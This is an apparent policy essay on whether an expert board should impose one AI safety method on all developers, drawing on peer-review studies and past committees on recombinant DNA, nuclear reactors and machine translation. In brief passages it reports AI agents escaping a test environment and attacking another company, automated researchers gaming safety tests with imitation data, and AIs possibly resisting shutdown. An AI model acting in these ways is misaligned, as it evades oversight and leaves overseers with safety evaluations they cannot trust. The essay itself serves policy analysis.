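AI has had at least one panel of this kind. In 2008 Eric Horvitz, then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, asked a group of leading researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. Horvitz and Bart Selman, a computer scientist at Cornell, chaired the panel. Members met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California, where biologists drew up guidelines on recombinant DNA in 1975.

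In its interim report of August 2009, the panel was sceptical about an "intelligence explosion", in which machines rapidly improve themselves, and about people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. It suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely and explaining why scientists were fairly comfortable about them. It also recommended more research on how to understand and verify the behaviour of complex systems, to reduce surprises.

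The panel's recommendation for research has held up much better than its reassurance. No large-scale loss of control has happened, but OpenAI's agents have broken out of a test environment and attacked another company, and the head of Anthropic wants the government to be able to stop a model's release. In 2009, a board with the AAAI panel's views and real power would have had little reason to set any minimum requirements for keeping AI under control. It would, in effect, have wrongly approved the whole field. But today's kind of language model did not exist then, and a strict rule written in 2009 would probably have covered the wrong technology.

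More recent forecasts have erred in the same direction. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). AI experts did better than the public and better than "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, but still underestimated progress. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's preference for the people running the projects, at least on how fast AI will advance. However, company leaders also have commercial reasons to predict rapid progress, so they may have been nearly right partly by luck. Todd's comparison also does not test who is better at judging danger.

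### How well people judge AI safety research

Experiments on AI safety research itself began to appear in 2026. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), an AI model wrote 135 research proposals in answer to 45 questions about AI safety. Ten safety researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four assigned to each question. The ten had six months to four years of experience in the field, so none was a senior scientist.

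Before discussion, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Across all the revised scores, agreement with researchers from the other pair was still only 49%. Agreement rose to 68% where a researcher reported strong confidence after the discussion, but fewer than one in five comparisons met that condition.

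Baig and colleagues kept only the confident judgements in which the two scores differed by at least two points. For the 92 pairs that remained, they estimate that experienced researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. The 77% therefore applies only to clear cases, while a board must also rule on unclear ones. It also measures agreement with another researcher, since nobody carried out the proposals to see which was better.

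Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 23% of cases they disagreed about a factual question, such as how well a technique would work on new problems. In 21% they weighed importance, novelty and practicality differently. In 17% one of them had misread the proposal. A board could prevent the misreadings by giving its members more time, and could settle some of the factual disputes by asking for an experiment. It would need to decide in advance how to weigh importance, novelty and practicality.

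The figures are also low outside AI safety. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) reports that scientists agree 61% of the time when they compare pairs of research ideas.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how well people's research ideas worked. They chose ten faults of AI models that existing tests can measure, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Teams of five AI agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, had up to 48 hours to invent training methods to reduce each fault in a small model, try them, read each other's results and try again. For comparison, 28 human researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method. These researchers had all published on at least one of the faults and averaged two and a half years in technical AI safety.

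The people submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults. On all seven, the best automated method beat the best human one, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to do so. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score, while six researchers' methods closed 20% on average. On three of the seven faults, no human idea earned any credit under the scoring rules, which required a method to improve results on every safety test without a significant loss of general ability.

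The contest favored the agents, because only they could learn from their failures. Their result is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck. Chen and colleagues add that stronger researchers at the leading companies might have done better. But they ran a second comparison that avoids part of this problem. They gave 30 teams of agents a human idea to start from and let another 30 choose their own direction, and the human ideas made no clear difference.

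If this result holds for harder problems, it counts against uniform rules. Suppose a board had required every developer to use the most promising human method. In this experiment, a better method would have been available within a day. A floor rule based on the test scores would have let developers switch to it.

The tests would have to be good, though. When the agents trained against only one test for a fault, the improvement did not carry over to other situations. Chen and colleagues also caught the agents cheating in 2.4% of their attempts, sometimes by building training data that imitated the test. Replacing human experts with automated ones would not remove shared mistakes either. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that 98% of the methods for sycophancy used the same basic technique, which came from a 2023 paper.

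### Telling bad from good and good from best

Much of this evidence fits the pattern that panels are better at telling bad work from good than good work from the best. A review board needs only the first skill to enforce a floor rule, but it needs the second to prescribe a method.

Studies like that of Gallo and colleagues provide the figures most often used to show that reviewers agree more about weak applications than strong ones. Gallo and colleagues counted an application as fundable if its two reviewers' scores averaged better than 2.0 on a scale where 1 is best. About 15% of applications met that threshold. The two reviewers agreed on 81% to 82% of the unfundable applications but only 33% to 35% of the fundable ones, and their expertise made almost no difference to these rates.

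Most of this contrast would appear even if reviewers scored at random, because most scores fall on the unfundable side of the line. Suppose two reviewers ignored the applications and drew their scores at random from a normal distribution with the mean and spread in Gallo and colleagues' data. They would agree on about 71% of the unfundable applications and 35% of the fundable ones. With the weak agreement that real reviewers showed, the expected figures are about 76% and 43%. The real contrast is somewhat sharper, but that could be because the scores don't follow a normal distribution. Gallo and colleagues also found that the two reviewers' scores were further apart for unfundable applications than for fundable ones, although unfundable scores have more room to vary.

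A fairer test compares how well the same kind of judge distinguishes large and small differences in quality. The NIH scores had some predictive value across all funded grants but little within the top 20%. Pier and colleagues found no agreement between reviewers on applications that were all good enough to eventually win funding. In TASTE, for confident judgements made after discussion, agreement rose from 68% to 83% when the minimum gap between two proposals on the same question was raised from one point to two, although this left only 18 pairs. For proposals on different questions, it rose from 64% to 79%, with 135 pairs.

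These results support a weaker version of the pattern, in which experts judge more reliably when the difference in quality is large, wherever on the scale it lies. They would presumably find it as hard to separate bad work from slightly worse work as to separate good work from slightly better work. A minimum standard is therefore easy to apply only if most projects are well above or well below it. For example, a board can easily judge whether a company has a safety team at all. If the board sets the minimum close to the level of most leading projects, its decisions will be about as unreliable as a funder's decisions near the cut-off.

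Recognising that work is poor is also different from finding what is wrong with it. *What Errors Do Peer Reviewers Detect, and Does Training Improve Their Ability to Detect Them?* (Schroter et al., 2008) reports an experiment in which researchers put nine major errors of method into each of three medical papers and sent the papers to 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a leading medical journal. On the first paper the reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, and training helped only a little. Five such reviewers would together find about 82% of the errors if every error were equally easy to spot and they missed errors independently. Real reviewers found some errors much more often than others, so the true figure would be lower. One undetected flaw may be enough to make an AI system dangerous, so reviewers' tendency to miss errors is the strongest reason to doubt that a board could enforce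 even a minimum standard by reading documents.

### From grants to safety decisions

Grant panels compare proposals because they cannot fund them all. A safety board would have no quota and could approve or refuse every project, so it would need a fixed standard. Studies of ranking provide little evidence of how well experts apply one. Some of the unfairness of grant review would disappear, since a project would no longer fail because a rival happened to get a generous reviewer.

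A safety board could also have much better evidence than grant reviewers, who usually have only a written plan and the applicant's record. A board that reviews a trained model can test it. Posner wanted boards that review research plans, as did Yampolskiy and Fox. Those boards would lack this advantage, so the grant studies are probably a fair guide to how well they would work.

Safety boards get worse feedback than research funders do. Funders can count citations after a few years, yet most have learned little about which of their reviewers judge well. A safety board might approve dangerous systems for years without an accident and take this as proof of its skill. Predicting citations is also a poor proxy for judging safety, because a panel that is right about the average project may still miss the one that causes a catastrophe.

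Finally, the material a board reviews may be misleading in a way that grant proposals seldom are. Developers increasingly support their decisions with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. AI agents are likely to do more and more of the research behind these arguments. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that this could lead researchers to believe that a badly misaligned AI is safe, even if the agents are not trying to sabotage the work. Chen and colleagues studied agents working on faults that tests could measure, but in research that is hard to check, people have to catch the errors using their own judgement. Ten safety researchers who read proposals for such research agreed with each other barely more often than they would have by chance.

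## What is lost when one committee's method binds every project

When experts' judgement is this uncertain, it matters a lot how many projects each decision affects. A mistake about one project mainly affects that project. But Yudkowsky's fourth and fifth premises both describe a uniform rule. The fourth is that a board would enforce its ideas on all the other projects too, and the fifth is that a project can obey a design rule without being safe.

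Yudkowsky wrote that making any one theory official, even his own, would be "poisonous to continued progress". He expected to improve on his theory with time.

### Methods that nobody tries

If the board makes every project use the wrong method, no project can produce results from the better one, so the board has little reason to change its mind.

Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked how many competing projects the US Air Force should run when it wants one new system. He thought parallel projects made most sense when the advance was large, nobody knew which design was best, and prototypes were cheap compared with the whole system. According to RAND's description of the paper, it may even be worth finishing several systems and testing them all before choosing one to produce.

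A small calculation shows why uncertainty favours variety. Suppose that success is worth 100 times the cost of trying one method, and that each method works with probability p, independently of the others. The nth method is worth trying if 100p(1 − p)^(n − 1) is more than 1. Six methods are therefore worth trying if each has a 50% chance of working, and 14 if each has a 20% chance.

AI safety meets Nelson's first two conditions easily. It meets the third for research on small models, where a team can test a new training method within hours, but not for a full-size frontier model. A failed frontier model could also do far more damage than a failed prototype aircraft. His argument therefore supports variety in research more than variety in what developers release. A uniform rule for released models alone would still let researchers study other methods, though companies would have less reason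 to fund research they could not use.

### Settling on a favourite too early

Scientists can also neglect good methods when no rule binds them. Wu and O'Connor (2022) review the theory in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* Much of it goes back to the philosopher Philip Kitcher, who argued that a field should divide its labour among several approaches even if everyone agrees on which looks best. Scientists' wish for credit may encourage this division, because each has a better chance of making the discovery with an approach that few others are working on.

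The philosopher Kevin Zollman used models of scientists in a network to study the problem. Each scientist repeatedly chooses between methods with unknown success rates, like a gambler choosing between slot machines. She uses the method she currently thinks is best, and updates her beliefs from her own results and those of the colleagues she hears from.

Suppose that method A works 70% of the time and method B 80%, but an unlucky run of trials convinces everyone that B works only 60% of the time. Everyone then uses A, which performs as expected, and nobody tests B again. When everyone hears every result, one unlucky run can mislead the whole field. In a less connected network, some scientists miss the bad news and continue to test B. Such networks settle on the better method more often, but they take longer. Stubborn scientists can have the same effect. A uniform rule removes this safeguard,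 because even scientists who still believe in B have to use A.

The evidence from outside the models is mixed. Wu and O'Connor cite an experiment in which teams of six built new technologies on earlier ones. Teams whose members saw all of each other's innovations failed to reach the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to reach them. In another experiment, poorly connected groups solved problems less well. Variety can also do harm. Doctors who keep testing a bad treatment harm their patients, and a field can split permanently into camps that ignore each other's evidence.

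Zollman's historical example has not held up well. In 1954 a gastroenterologist named Palmer examined 1,180 people and reported no bacteria in their stomach linings. On the usual account, his study ended research into bacteria as a cause of stomach ulcers for decades, until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall showed that a bacterium causes most of them. Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (*Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, 2021) searched the English-language literature from the decade before Palmer's study and found that researchers had already largely abandoned the bacterial theory, because earlier bacteriologists had blamed the wrong microbes and an operation that reduced stomach acid seemed to work. The field still settled on the wrong answer, but Palmer's study was not the cause.

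A central body could even protect a variety of approaches. Wu and O'Connor suggest that research funders put most of their money into the leading approaches and reserve a smaller share for the rest. The danger in premise 4 therefore comes from imposing one method on every project, not from having a committee.

### Influence over the board

Yudkowsky also feared that politics would replace "the free exchange of ideas and fair combat of opinions". A uniform rule gives companies a strong reason to lobby, since a developer whose method becomes compulsory avoids the cost of switching and imposes that cost on its rivals.

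Suppose five developers use five different methods, and switching would cost each of them $1 billion. In a standard model of lobbying, a developer's chance of having its method chosen equals its share of total lobbying spending. Each developer then spends $160 million, or $800 million in total, and none of that money makes any system safer. Under a floor rule there is less to win, because each developer can keep its method. Developers would still lobby over how high the floor should be and which tests should count.

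Open debate does not keep out industry money either. Wu and O'Connor recount that tobacco companies funded research on asbestos to create doubt about whether smoking was a main cause of lung disease. When scientists use many methods, an industry can also fund the ones that give convenient results. A board might resist this influence better than a scattered field, but a company that won over the board would gain much more.

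### Compliance without safety

Premise 5 rests on the comparison with a law that requires modular code. A programmer who misses the point of such a law can obey it in appearance only. Yudkowsky had seen something similar in AI projects that advertised systems with the same architecture as the human brain. These systems turned out to have the architecture of an earthworm's brain, or neurons too simple even for that.

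Making a feature compulsory also makes it weaker evidence that a project understands safety. Suppose half of all projects understand safety and all of these use a certain design feature, while only 10% of the others do. A project with the feature then has a 91% chance of understanding safety. If a law requires the feature and 90% of the others copy it, the chance falls to 53%, and an inspector learns almost nothing by finding it.

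A published safety policy can have the same weakness. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) concludes that the public cannot rely on the framework to prevent harm. A board might have written a tighter policy than the one OpenAI wrote for itself, but tighter wording would not help with a requirement that depends on the developer's understanding.

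Premise 5 is weaker for simple precautions, since a lock on a server room works even if the engineers think it is pointless. It is also weaker for a rule that sets a minimum standard using good tests that developers have not seen, because a system cannot pass those tests on appearance alone.

### One accurate judge for everyone

All these costs are larger if the board chooses badly. But a group can lose even by sharing a judge who is more accurate than any of its members, as Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*. In their main model, two firms each hire one person from the same pool. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate ranking from an algorithm available to both. The firms then hire in random order, each taking its highest-ranked candidate still available. Sometimes each firm does better with the algorithm whatever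 the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

The loss comes from the second hire. If the firms share a ranking, the second firm often gets the runner-up, so one bad ranking can spoil both choices. If the second firm has its own ranking, it gets the top remaining candidate on that independent ranking. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to a committee with two posts to fill, which may do better to fill one, then meet the next day and rank the remaining candidates again.

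The result depends on two conditions:

- When two independent, equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must still be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list.
- The firm that hires second must be better off, on average, when the firm before it used a less accurate ranking.

Both conditions always hold in the Mallows model, a standard model in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order. In Plackett-Luce, another standard model, the first condition never holds and sharing does no harm.

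The loss can be very small. Suppose two research groups choose from three safety methods worth 100, 50 and 0, and errors follow the Mallows model. If each group has its own judge, who puts the best method first 57% of the time, the two chosen methods are worth an average of 124.1 in total. If they share a judge who does so 60% of the time, the total is 123.6, although each group would still choose the shared judge. Kleinberg and Raghavan give an example with a loss of about 4%.

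Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) proved in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the firms' own choices always achieve at least half of the best possible total value, provided that no candidate has a negative value and the rankings are more likely to put any two candidates in the right order than the wrong one. They find this reassuring, which is reasonable for hiring, but losing half the value of AI safety research would be serious. The guarantee also disappears if the judges are badly biased.

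The hiring model fits a board that ranks research proposals for a whole field better than a uniform rule. Two firms cannot hire the same person, so they hire different people even when they share a ranking. Under a uniform rule, every project uses the same method, so none tries the second-ranked one.

### When a shared method helps

Suppose five projects use different methods, and each project has a 50% chance of being safe, independently of the others. A board then replaces these methods with one that has a 40% chance of making all five projects safe and otherwise fails for all of them. The board's method is less likely to work than each project's own, but whether the board does harm depends on how many projects have to be safe.

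| Safe projects needed | Chance with separate methods | Chance with the board's method |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 97% | 40% |
| At least 2 | 81% | 40% |
| At least 3 | 50% | 40% |
| At least 4 | 19% | 40% |
| All 5 | 3% | 40% |

The economist Jack Hirshleifer coined the terms "weakest-link" and "best-shot", used in the first and last rows, in 1983. In his weakest-link example, each resident of an island builds the sea wall along his own stretch of coast, so the height of the lowest wall determines whether everyone floods. In a best-shot case, several batteries fire at one incoming missile, and a single hit saves the city.

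The table gives an answer to Yudkowsky's question about how much "chaos" a board would cause. In a best-shot case, even a fairly good board would do great damage by imposing one method. In a weakest-link case, a mediocre board can help a lot, because separate methods give five chances for something to go wrong. But the board helps in the last row only if each project's own chance of being safe is below about 83%. If each had a 90% chance, all five would be safe 59% of the time, and the board's method would make things worse.

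A floor rule does well in the first row but less well in the last. If it raised each project's chance of being safe to 70% and left the methods independent, at least one would be safe 99.8% of the time, but all five would be safe only 17% of the time. That is better than the 3% without a board, but much worse than the 40% under the uniform rule. The earlier comparison of floor and uniform rules didn't show this weakness because it measured competence but not whether projects fail together.

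### Which case advanced AI resembles

Many writers on catastrophic risk describe cases where safety depends on the weakest link. *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity* (2016) warns that a single failure of a superintelligent system might be an existential disaster, with no chance to learn from it. On misuse, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that one company's strong security gives limited protection if its competitors release vulnerable systems. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that one developer's carelessness could devastate the whole industry.

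Yudkowsky used weakest-link reasoning himself in 2001. He imagined a solar system with many independent superintelligences, most of them good, and compared waiting for a hostile one to turning over cards until the ace of spades appears. If each new AI had a 5% chance of being hostile, there would be a 36% chance that none of the first 20 were hostile and an 8% chance that none of the first 50 were.

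But Yudkowsky expected the first Friendly AI to prevent this. It would probably become a kind of operating system for the solar system and stop anyone from building a dangerous rival. In that case only the first project matters. In the five-project example, its chance of being safe is 50% with its own method and 40% with the board's, however many rivals it has. If the leader is better than average and has a 70% chance of being safe, using the board's method lowers that by 30 percentage points. This explains why Yudkowsky cared so much about who leads and less about how a board could help the weakest project.

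Finding a safety method and using it are also different problems. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) defines a public good as something available to all that people can use without reducing the supply. A published safety method is close to this, so finding one is roughly a best-shot case, because one team can succeed and the others can copy it. Using the method is closer to a weakest-link case, because a single developer that doesn't use it may harm everyone. A uniform rule is therefore most useful after a method has been shown to work and most harmful while the field is still searching for one, as it is now for systems much more capable than people.

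But copying may not be easy. Blomquist and colleagues point out that some safety measures also make AI more capable, which gives states a reason to keep them secret.

The weakest-link view can also overlook the danger of many systems failing together. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) reviewed research that connects AI safety with AI ethics and found only six papers on why individually safe systems may be unsafe together. One concern is that AI agents built from the same components could share vulnerabilities. If people could contain one dangerous AI with the help of safe ones, the worst outcome would be for all the AIs to fail at once. In the five-project example, that happens 3% of the time with separate methods and 60% with the board's method.

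### What a board might have required in 2001, 2012 and 2020

Nobody knows which method a past board would have made compulsory, but the ideas of each period allow some guesses.

A committee choosing one method for every project in 2001 would probably have chosen Asimov-style laws, as Yudkowsky expected. Today's models have nowhere to put such a law, because engineers don't write out their behaviour line by line. Written rules are now used in a different way. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) describes a training method in which one AI judges another's answers against a written "constitution". These rules influence what the model learns, but it can still break them.

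In autumn 2012 a neural network from the University of Toronto won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and helped to start the present AI boom. A board that met that spring might well have preferred systems whose reasoning people could read or prove correct, because neural networks were still a minority interest. A rule that required proof would have excluded today's models. Dung and Mai note that it is hard to prove mathematically that a neural network is safe, and that most attempts to make AI safe by design either avoid neural networks or depart far from standard training methods. The rule would have denied the public everything useful that these models do and left the technology to countries without the rule, though people who think current AI is too dangerous might still call it a success.

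By 2020 a board would have had better options. One was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), published in 2017. People judge a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their judgements, and training rewards the answers the second model rates highly. Two others, debate and amplification, dated from 2018. In debate, two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. In amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AIs, and a new AI learns to do the whole task.

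A board that chose RLHF would look wise today, because by 2025 RLHF was a standard part of training many language models. But if the board had also required human judges, it would have banned the AI feedback that developers introduced in 2022. If it had chosen debate or amplification instead, every developer might now be struggling to make that method work. Dung and Mai explain that both methods assume a model acquires its abilities and its good behaviour in the same process, whereas today's models acquire most of their abilities first.

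A board could correct such mistakes by revising its rule every year or two. But it would need evidence that another method was better, and its rule would have prevented developers from producing much of that evidence. A floor rule from 2020 that required outsiders to try to get dangerous help from a model before its release would have stayed useful longer, although the board would have had to replace the tests as models improved.

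### Developers who converge without a board

Projects may use similar methods even if a board leaves them alone, contrary to what Premise 4 assumes. Dung and Mai describe a standard recipe behind the leading models, which are trained on a huge body of data, then fine-tuned on examples of good answers, then trained with RLHF. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, though there is limited evidence that these work in the long run. An economics paper, *The simple economics of research portfolios*, offers a general reason for convergence. Many of the possible approaches to a scientific problem are public knowledge, so rivals choose from much the same list.

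If projects converge on the same method, the cases for and against a uniform rule both weaken. If there is a 50% chance that the five projects in the table share a method, so that they all succeed or all fail, the chance that at least one is safe without a board falls from 97% to 73%, and the chance that all are safe rises from 3% to 27%. Imposing the board's method, which has a 40% chance of being safe, then does less damage in a best-shot case and less good in a weakest-link case than it would if the projects' methods were independent. If the chance of a shared method is 80%, the chance that all five are safe without a board is 41%, slightly higher than with the board, so the weakest-link argument for this board disappears.

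Shared weaknesses also matter inside a single project. Dung and Mai consider a developer who uses ten safety techniques, each of which fails 10% of the time. They calculate that all ten would fail at once one time in 10 billion if the failures were independent, but one time in ten if they always coincided. After comparing seven techniques, they tentatively conclude that many of the conditions in which one fails also affect others. They recommend that researchers should often favour a technique that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable by itself.

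When developers settle on the same method voluntarily, the choice is easier to reverse than a uniform rule, because a developer that finds a fault can change its method without asking anyone. Dung and Mai want the field to keep other methods in reserve in case, for example, AIs trained in the current way begin to resist being shut down. A uniform rule would make this harder, but competition also gives companies little reason to pay for methods they do not expect to use.

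## Four committees that ruled on a whole field

Some real committees, unlike the imagined AI boards of 2001 and 2012, have ruled on a whole field. Two American committees judged whether work was safe enough to go ahead, one on altered DNA and the other on nuclear reactors. The other two considered which approach to pursue. An American panel judged machine translation in 1966, and by the end of 1969 Soviet scientists and officials had settled on one design for most of the country's general-purpose computers. People remember these cases because something dramatic followed, so the cases are not a fair sample of what committees do.

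### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from one organism to DNA from another and grow the result in bacteria, usually *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. Some worried that bacteria carrying genes from, for example, a tumour virus might escape and infect people. In 1974 a group of leading researchers asked their colleagues to postpone the riskiest experiments. That October, according to the National Academies, NIH created the committee that became the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee. In early 1975 scientists who met at Asilomar proposed that research proceed with safeguards matched to the risks of each kind of experiment.

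The committee, made up of scientists and laymen, spent its first year turning this into rules, which NIH issued as guidelines in June 1976. *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* (Talbot, 1983) explains that the guidelines assigned each type of experiment a level of physical and biological containment. The physical levels ran from P1, an ordinary tidy laboratory, to P4, a sealed laboratory like those used for the deadliest germs. Biological containment meant working with bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory. At the middle level, EK2, no more than one bacterium in 100 million could maintain the foreign DNA under conditions meant to resemble those outside.

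NIH banned some experiments. Scientists could not clone DNA from the more dangerous disease-causing organisms, give bacteria the genes for potent toxins such as botulinum, or release altered organisms into the environment. They also could not make a microbe resistant to a useful drug unless the microbe was known to acquire that resistance in nature.

The physical levels were close to a floor rule, since a laboratory could run any experiment in a room that met the standard. The biological levels worked more like a uniform rule. Researchers had to use NIH-certified bacteria and vectors (the loops of DNA that carry a gene into a bacterium), and very few were certified at first.

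The race to make human insulin shows how this set researchers back. Diabetics then depended on insulin from pigs and cattle, and three groups wanted to make the human version in bacteria: Walter Gilbert's at Harvard, another at the University of California, San Francisco, and Genentech, a new company. In early 1977, Axel Ullrich of the San Francisco group cloned the rat insulin gene in a vector that the committee had provisionally approved in January but the NIH director had not yet certified. When the group learned on 1 March that it had broken the rules, it destroyed the clones and repeated the work with a certified vector.

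Working with human genes was harder still. It generally required a P4 laboratory, because bacteria weak enough for the top level of biological containment did not exist yet. In September 1978 Gilbert's team flew to England to use a P4 laboratory at Porton Down, a military research site. They got rat insulin instead of human insulin, because material from their earlier experiments had contaminated the samples. Genentech announced the same month that its bacteria had made human insulin.

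The guidelines bound only scientists who took NIH money, so they didn't cover Genentech, which had private investors. But the company might well have won anyway. It had cleverly built its insulin gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells, which also avoided most of the hazard that P4 was meant to contain. And Harvard's samples could have become contaminated in any laboratory. More worryingly, if the work had been dangerous, the main threat would have come from the group outside the rules. Senators Jacob Javits and Edward Kennedy had seen this gap in July 1976 and urged President Ford to make sure that researchers in every sector followed the guidelines. Congress considered several bills to extend them but passed none.

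The committee's best quality was that it changed its mind. In 1977 specialists in infectious disease concluded that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* was too weak to become an epidemic germ by accident. NIH scientists then carried out the kind of experiment people had feared, inside a P4 laboratory. They put the genes of a mouse tumour virus into the bacteria, exposed mice to the bacteria, and found them far less infectious than the virus itself. Looser guidelines took effect on 2 January 1979, thirty months after the originals, and later versions exempted most experiments. The ban on releasing organisms became a requirement to get approval for each release.

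NIH could do this quickly because it is not a regulatory agency. The committee only makes recommendations to the director, according to an NIH description of its role, and the director could amend guidelines much more easily than a regulator can amend regulations. NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research* (1996) describes the agency's proposal that July to abolish the committee and leave the approval of human gene transfer to the Food and Drug Administration, which had the legal authority. The committee survived with a smaller role.

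Talbot could still describe the risks as hypothetical in 1983, and nobody has traced an epidemic to this kind of research, so the committee was right to relax its rules. It is harder to say whether it was right to be strict at first. The strict rules delayed some laboratories by a year or two, which seems reasonable for finding out whether the research was dangerous. But the case doesn't show how the committee would have handled a technology that turned out to be deadly.

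### Reactor safeguards

After the Second World War, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) both built the United States' reactors and judged whether they were safe. In June 1947 it set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee of outside experts, chaired by the physicist Edward Teller. *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan and Walker, 1984), a history sponsored by the present regulator, describes the committee's procedure. The designers of each reactor had to imagine the worst possible accident and include equipment to guarantee that it could not happen. Committee members then tried to think of a worse one. If they thought of a plausible one, they sent the designers back to do more work.

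This was a floor rule, and the designers' analysis was an early form of safety case. One of the original members, an engineer, thought safeguards should rest on experience instead of theory and resigned after the first meeting. Teller replied that the usual method of trial and error was intolerable when one error could endanger a city. He recalled that friends called his group the Committee for Reactor Prevention.

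In 1953 the AEC merged it with a second committee, on reactor sites, to form the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards. The AEC usually valued the committee's advice but did not have to take it. That became a public issue in 1956, when a group of companies led by the head of Detroit Edison wanted to build a fast breeder reactor, a type that makes at least as much fuel as it uses. The site was on Lake Erie, about 30 miles from both Detroit and Toledo, and the reactor was to produce 100 megawatts of electricity. The AEC's own experimental breeder, in Idaho, produced 1.7, and part of its core had melted during a test in November 1955.

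On 6 June 1956 the committee wrote that there was "insufficient information" to give assurance that the reactor could run at that site without danger to the public. It asked for a larger programme of experiments and for results from the AEC's next breeder, which would not operate until 1959. The members agreed on the letter but differed in how confident they were that the experiments would provide the assurance they wanted. Harvey Brooks, a Harvard physicist, was about 95% confident, while some of his colleagues were only 50% confident. The lack of a prototype troubled Brooks most. He wrote that new technologies always produce surprises, many of which concern "matters of apparently trivial detail".

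The AEC's staff accepted the list of unsolved problems but were more optimistic about solving them. On 1 August the commissioners voted three to one for a construction permit, on condition that the company resolve the safety questions before operating the reactor. The chairman, Lewis Strauss, who was promoting the industry he was also supposed to regulate, had already told a congressional hearing that he would attend the ground-breaking ceremony on 8 August.

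The committee's doubts became public only because Thomas Murray, the commissioner who voted no, read its conclusions aloud at the same series of hearings. At first, the AEC would release the full letter only with a request that Congress keep it confidential. Its officials argued that publication would make experts less candid and that good people might stop serving. Three labour unions then petitioned to suspend the permit, and the AEC released the letter in October.

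Congress settled the argument in 1957. A new law made the committee permanent, required its reports to be public and required a public hearing on each reactor, according to *ACRS History* from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's regulatory work. The committee still had no veto. The officials' fears about candour seem to have been wrong. Richard Meserve, a former NRC chairman quoted by the American Nuclear Society, thought that Teller's group had established a lasting willingness to give frank views even when they were unpopular.

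The Lake Erie reactor, named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, started up in 1963. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked the flow of coolant and part of the core melted. The metal was a late addition meant to make the reactor safer, the sort of detail Brooks had in mind. No one was hurt and the public was in no danger, so the AEC's staff could also say their confidence in the design's protections had been reasonable.

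Critics often say that American reactor regulation favours familiar designs, and the 1956 dispute gives them some support. Mazuzan and Walker point out that the AEC had just issued two other construction permits without any uproar, both for light-water reactors, which are cooled by ordinary water and which its experts knew much better. A committee that wants operating experience will always be harder on an untried design, which cannot gain that experience without a permit. In 1971 the AEC adopted general design criteria that set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants similar to those it had already licensed. Anyone who wanted to build another kind of reactor had to work out with the regulator which criteria applied.

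Still, light water had other advantages. The US Navy had chosen it for submarines, and large manufacturers had invested in it. The Fermi reactor also got its permit despite the committee. The committee later drew up the first set of numerical safety goals for American nuclear plants, helping to produce a limit on risk that applies to any design, whatever its coolant.

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to cut the committee's personnel and functions to the legal minimum and to limit its licensing reviews to what is novel or noteworthy. The order also requires the NRC to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety, according to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Fact Sheet President Trump Nuclear Energy EOs* (2025). It set deadlines of 23 February 2026 for proposing new rules and 23 November for publishing final ones. The committee has complied,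 and the NRC has published a flowchart of how the committee's reviews now work. Under a June 2025 notice, summarised in PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Experts Meet, Ditch the Dull Reviews*, the committee will do other work only when the Commission directs it to.

The president could shrink the committee but could not abolish it, because Congress had written it into law. There is a decent case for the new focus, since outside experts have more to add on a new type of reactor than on the tenth copy of an old one. But somebody has to decide what is noteworthy before the committee has looked, and nobody would have listed a small piece of metal.

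### ALPAC and machine translation

In the decade to 1965 the US government spent about $20 million on machine translation, mostly from Russian, because it wanted to follow Soviet science. By 1964 the funding agencies had become concerned at the lack of progress, and they had the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. WordDisk's *ALPAC* lists seven members, led by John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. The others included linguists, a psychologist and computer scientists. Two members, David Hays and Anthony Oettinger, had worked on machine translation, and Oettinger had grown disillusioned with it. One linguist, Charles Hockett, resigned before the committee wrote its report.

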